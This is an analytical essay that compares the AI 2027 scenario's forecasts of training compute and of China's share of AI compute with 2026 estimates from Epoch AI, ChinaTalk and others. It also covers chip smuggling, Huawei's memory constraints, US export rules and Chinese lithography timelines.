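The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, two months after Dean's date for Agent-0, which he forecast would use twice as much training compute. Grok 4 was still about 2.5 times above Epoch's 4x trend. Dean's forecast for Agent-1, due in February 2026, was eight times Grok 4's training compute, and Epoch knew of no run near that size.

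Anthropic's figures are lower still. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of these models therefore used less than a fortieth of Agent-1's training compute.

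A shortage of chips can't explain this. Anthropic had at least about 1M H100e at the end of 2025, enough to perform 1e26 FLOP in about three and a half days at one-third utilization.

Anthropic's spending suggests that most of its research computing is not used for the final training of the models it releases. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training models, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company expenses, which relies on reporting by The Information. OpenAI spent $16 billion that year on an average of about 1M H100e, or $16,000 each. At that price, $4.1 billion would rent about 260,000 H100e for a year, enough for 2.7e27 FLOP, or more than 25 training runs of 1e26 FLOP.

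The rest could have gone to experiments, abandoned runs, synthetic data or models that Anthropic has not released. Dean assigned 40% of the leading company's computing power in 2025 to training runs and only 5% to experiments. If Anthropic is typical, he correctly forecast how much computing power a leading company would have, but greatly overestimated how much of it would go into one model.

AI could keep pace with the AI 2027 scenario even if training runs use much less compute than Dean forecasts, because better algorithms also improve capability. Kaplan says they have contributed more than anything else to recent gains.

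### What undisclosed runs could change

Kaplan's statement is about most of the models Anthropic has released, so the largest could have used more than 1e26. His charts also include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out. The November model is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

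Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have taken more than 1e26 FLOP to train, and suggested 3e26 as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. He expects pretraining for the company's next larger model, which Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, to need about 1.5e27 FLOP. That would be close to Epoch's trend and about a fifth of the pretraining compute that Dean's figures imply for Agent-2. Nesov's numbers are guesses, and he lowered his estimates for earlier Claude models after Kaplan's disclosure.

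Much less is known about the other companies. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Epoch's estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of up to 30, and that almost none exist for the leading models of the past year. Grok 4 may top the list only because outsiders can estimate its training compute but can't estimate it for newer models.

OpenAI had enough chips for a run on Dean's scale. With 40% of the 1.7M H100e it had at the end of 2025, it could perform about 7e27 FLOP in a year, more than Agent-1 needed. It could also be partway through a run the size of Agent-2. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI has put that much of its compute into one model, and Anthropic's disclosure makes it less likely that leading companies do.

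### Why growth should slow

A leading company's stock of chips can grow faster than the world's only while other users still hold a share for it to take. Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and grow 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

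After that, training runs can grow only as fast as the world's AI compute. To keep them growing 4x a year, companies would have to more than double their spending on AI chips and data centers every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. With flat spending, companies could still train larger models, since new chips add to the stock and keep improving, but the runs would grow more slowly.

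Growth also slows after 2027 on Dean's assumptions, which put the world's stock at between 370M and 660M H100e during 2030. A company that had 20% of those chips and used a fifth of its share to train one model for a year could reach about 2e29 FLOP, the amount Epoch AI considered feasible. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes only about 1% of a year's computation on 1M H100e. If the company used 1% of its share instead, the total would be about 1e28 FLOP, half of what Dean forecast for March 2027.

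## How much of the world's AI compute will China have?

In Dean's forecast, China's share of the world's AI compute falls slightly, from about 14% at the end of 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027. Based on his world totals, China's compute grows from 1.2M to 13M H100e over that period. Dean expects the leading US companies to take a growing share of the world's AI chips, but very little of that gain comes out of China's share.

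The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Dean expects enforcement to stay poor and large-scale smuggling to continue. He also expects Chinese companies to keep using chips in Malaysia and Singapore, and China's own factories to produce large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's.

Dean's figures for ownership are lower than his figures for use. China's four biggest technology companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) own 9% of the world's AI compute in 2024 and 8% in 2027. To get from ownership to use, he adds half of what the "rest of the world" owns, because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore. That gives 9% plus 4.5%, or about 14%, for 2024, but only 10.5% for 2027, which is 2.5 points below his figure for use. The difference may be chips that he expects other Chinese organizations to smuggle in.

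### One national project

The larger change in Dean's forecast is in how China uses its chips. By 2027 it devotes 90% of them to developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) and moves toward a single national effort with 12% of the world's compute.

Dean's text gives two conflicting starting points for late 2024. In one place, China uses 20% of its compute for advanced AI, or 3% of the world total. In another, it uses 40%, which Dean puts at 2% of the world total, although 40% of China's 14% share would be nearly 6%. The share of world compute that China uses for advanced AI therefore rises four- to sixfold on Dean's stated totals, but only about twofold if the 40% is right.

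China could make up for much of its chip shortage by concentrating its chips in one project. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a follow-up to AI 2027, gives China 15% of the world's advanced chips and the US 75%. If China put two-thirds of its share into one project, that project would have 10% of the world's advanced chips, not far behind a leading American company with 15 to 20%.

In the scenario, this merger starts in 2026 and is nearly complete by 2027. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page still described six leading Chinese AI companies with separate businesses. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A government could pool its companies' chips quickly, but China would have to move fast to meet Dean's date.

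### What China owns and what it uses

Epoch's 2024 report covers US electricity and world chip supply, but it has no forecast for China to compare with Dean's. Epoch has since measured China's share, and its figures differ mainly in which chips they include.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) gives the lowest estimate, that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but excludes smuggled chips and any compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

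Later that month, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added an estimate for smuggling of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method, which gives about 530,000, starts from indictments and press investigations alleging that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100e, and assumes that these cases are about a quarter of the total. The other, which gives about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by how much each one sells. Neither method is precise, since nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. But even the low end of the interval is a large addition to the roughly 1.2 million H100e that China bought legally or made itself.

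Smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's stock, which raises China's share to 8 or 9%. Epoch AI reached a similar figure in October 2026. Using customs records and Chinese production data, it estimated that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the US. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same analysis that the US took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

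Customs records can also reveal some smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

For use, the closest match to Dean's definition is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which puts the total at 2.8M H100e, with a range of 1.8M to 4.8M:

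- 0.46M from legal purchases of foreign chips
- 0.45M from smuggling
- 0.90M from Chinese chipmakers
- 1.03M from chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely

China's estimated compute of about 2.8M H100e is 14% of the 20M H100e in Epoch's world total, the same share that Dean gave for late 2024. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute China's AI models would need and also got about 2.8M.

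The estimate of the compute China uses remotely is the weakest. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9M H100e, and cloud companies don't publish the real number. Adding even the low end of that range to ChinaTalk's other three categories would give China 12% of the world's AI compute.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
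| Dean, 2024 and 2027 | Owned by the four biggest companies | 9%, then 8% |
| Dean, 2024 and 2027 | Used by China | 14%, then 13% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | Ended up in China | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | Used by China, including remotely | 14% |

Dean's figure for the compute China uses therefore looks about right so far. His figure for the compute it owns is probably somewhat high, because he attributes about as much to four companies alone as Epoch finds in the whole country.

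### Why the unit matters

Juijn and colleagues calculate from Epoch's ownership data that China has about 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100e but 11.5% measured in gigawatts. This implies that China's chips draw about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as chips elsewhere.

Dean measures shares in H100e, so the 11.5% doesn't support his 12 to 13%, even though the figures are close. If China owned 12% of the world's H100e and its chips were still this inefficient, it would have about a quarter of the world's AI power capacity.

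The same problem affects the forecasts for 2031. Juijn and colleagues expect China's share to rise to around 15% by then, and say this is in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. An early draft of *Europe 2031* gives more of the Project's numbers, which show China's share rising from 11% in 2026 to nearly 16% by the end of the decade. Juijn and colleagues treat these as shares of gigawatts. At today's ratio, 15% of the world's AI power would be only about 7% of its H100e, much less than the share Dean forecast for China in 2027.

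H100e is also a biased measure, because it reflects only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H200's speed but plenty of fast memory, which matters more for running a model than for training it. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5M H20s as 224,000 H100e, but notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running models. Slower chips like the H20 also help explain why China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, as 何 reports, but only 10% of the compute.

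### Huawei and the memory shortage

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year. Much of that output depended on foreign parts. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung.

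Patel and colleagues expected the HBM to run out. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make enough processors for over 5 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, but the memory maker CXMT would produce only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000. They thought Huawei couldn't make even a million chips that year without more foreign HBM.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* put Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5M chips. The two estimates nearly agree on Chinese HBM, which supports 240,000 chips in Epoch's model. They differ because Huawei put slower memory, which Chinese firms can already make in quantity, into about 750,000 chips designed for the part of running a model that needs less memory speed. Leftover and smuggled HBM covers the remaining 510,000. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading models, so Huawei has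 got around the HBM shortage more in the number of chips it can make than in their quality.

Those 1.5M chips equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23M that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1M H100e a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also had ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM, which Epoch considers implausible, that figure would rise to 11%.

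Dean's view that Chinese chips would be around three years behind was close but slightly generous to China. Epoch expects a gap of three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

China can't reach 13M H100e by the end of 2027 through domestic production alone. Starting from ChinaTalk's 2.8M, it would need access to another 10M. If Huawei repeats its 2026 output in 2027, it will supply less than 2M of them, and according to ChinaTalk, all the other Chinese chipmakers together had sold about 200,000 H100e. Most of the rest would have to be foreign chips that China buys, smuggles or rents, so Dean's forecast depends mainly on US policy.

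### US export rules in 2026

US export policy has both tightened and loosened. In December 2025, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, a far better chip than the H20. Exporters must show that the sales won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The think tank IFP notes that the rule includes no method for judging this. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its count because the orders were still unconfirmed.

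*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Epoch's average power per chip, that is about 1M H100e, which is above Epoch's central estimate for smuggling but within its range. The figure may include chips from 2026. By December 2026 the US was tightening its controls, and the paper describes a new interim rule from the Commerce Department and two bills before Congress. The Remote Access Security Act covers chips that Chinese companies use over the cloud, and the MATCH Act would block sales of the DUV machines that China can still import.

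Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. They are the easiest to take away, because a cloud company can cut off a customer, while smuggled servers can't be recalled. A strict rule on remote access could push the share of AI compute China uses well below Dean's 13%, perhaps to around 9 or 10%. Large sales of H200s would raise it. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group considers a middle path between deal-making with China and robust enforcement more likely than either.

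### When China could make its own lithography machines

After 2027, China's share depends more on what it can manufacture. Its factories use imported DUV machines to make chips at 7 nanometers, a generation that TSMC began producing in 2018. Export controls have kept them from getting any EUV machines.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 report by the AI Futures Project with the publication The Substrate, estimates when China could replace these imports. Its two milestones are the large-scale commercial use of Chinese DUV machines for 7-nanometer chips and of Chinese EUV machines for 5-nanometer chips. It then applies ASML's history in two ways.

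The first is based on how long the whole industry took. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, and TSMC used EUV for 5-nanometer production 23 years later, in 2020. At the same pace, China would reach that point in 2038 if its effort began with its *Made in China 2025* plan in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021.

The Project's second method compares China's best EUV machine, a prototype, with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometer production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the Chinese prototype could produce EUV light but was far from making working chips.

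| Method | Chinese DUV, 7 nm | Chinese EUV, 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the industry's development | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Closest ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are starting points based on one company's experience. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked for ASML, has hired former ASML engineers and can take imported machines apart. AI may also speed up the software and simulation work, though the Project calls the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty. China could also be slower, because its chipmakers have avoided domestic machines whenever they could use ASML's, and a new machine improves only when a factory runs real wafers through it. China's suppliers of optics and chemicals are also weaker than ASML's were.

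Dylan Patel expects faster progress. In March 2026 he predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines. The two forecasts may barely conflict on EUV. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so a Chinese one in 2030 would be compatible with commercial use in the late 2030s. The disagreement over DUV, of roughly five years, looks more real, unless Patel means machines that work but don't yet support mass production at 7 nanometers.

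### Why a slower timeline favors China

The AI 2027 scenario places the decisive period in 2027 and 2028, before any of these machines could matter. The AI Futures Project accepts that if AI progress is slower and that period comes in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, because it will have had time to build its own chip industry and can add electricity more easily than the US. The Project thought that with weak export controls, China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and the US lead in AI could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict controls on equipment and components could delay Chinese chip independence until the late 2030s.

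The early end of that range now looks optimistic for China, at least if it has to rely on its own chips. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12M to 18M H100e in 2030 in a favorable case for Chinese memory production. Extending Dean's assumptions gives world production of 288M H100e that year, so Huawei's share would be 4 to 6%. A slower timeline helps China most if it lasts well into the 2030s, or if the US lets China buy and rent foreign chips in the meantime.
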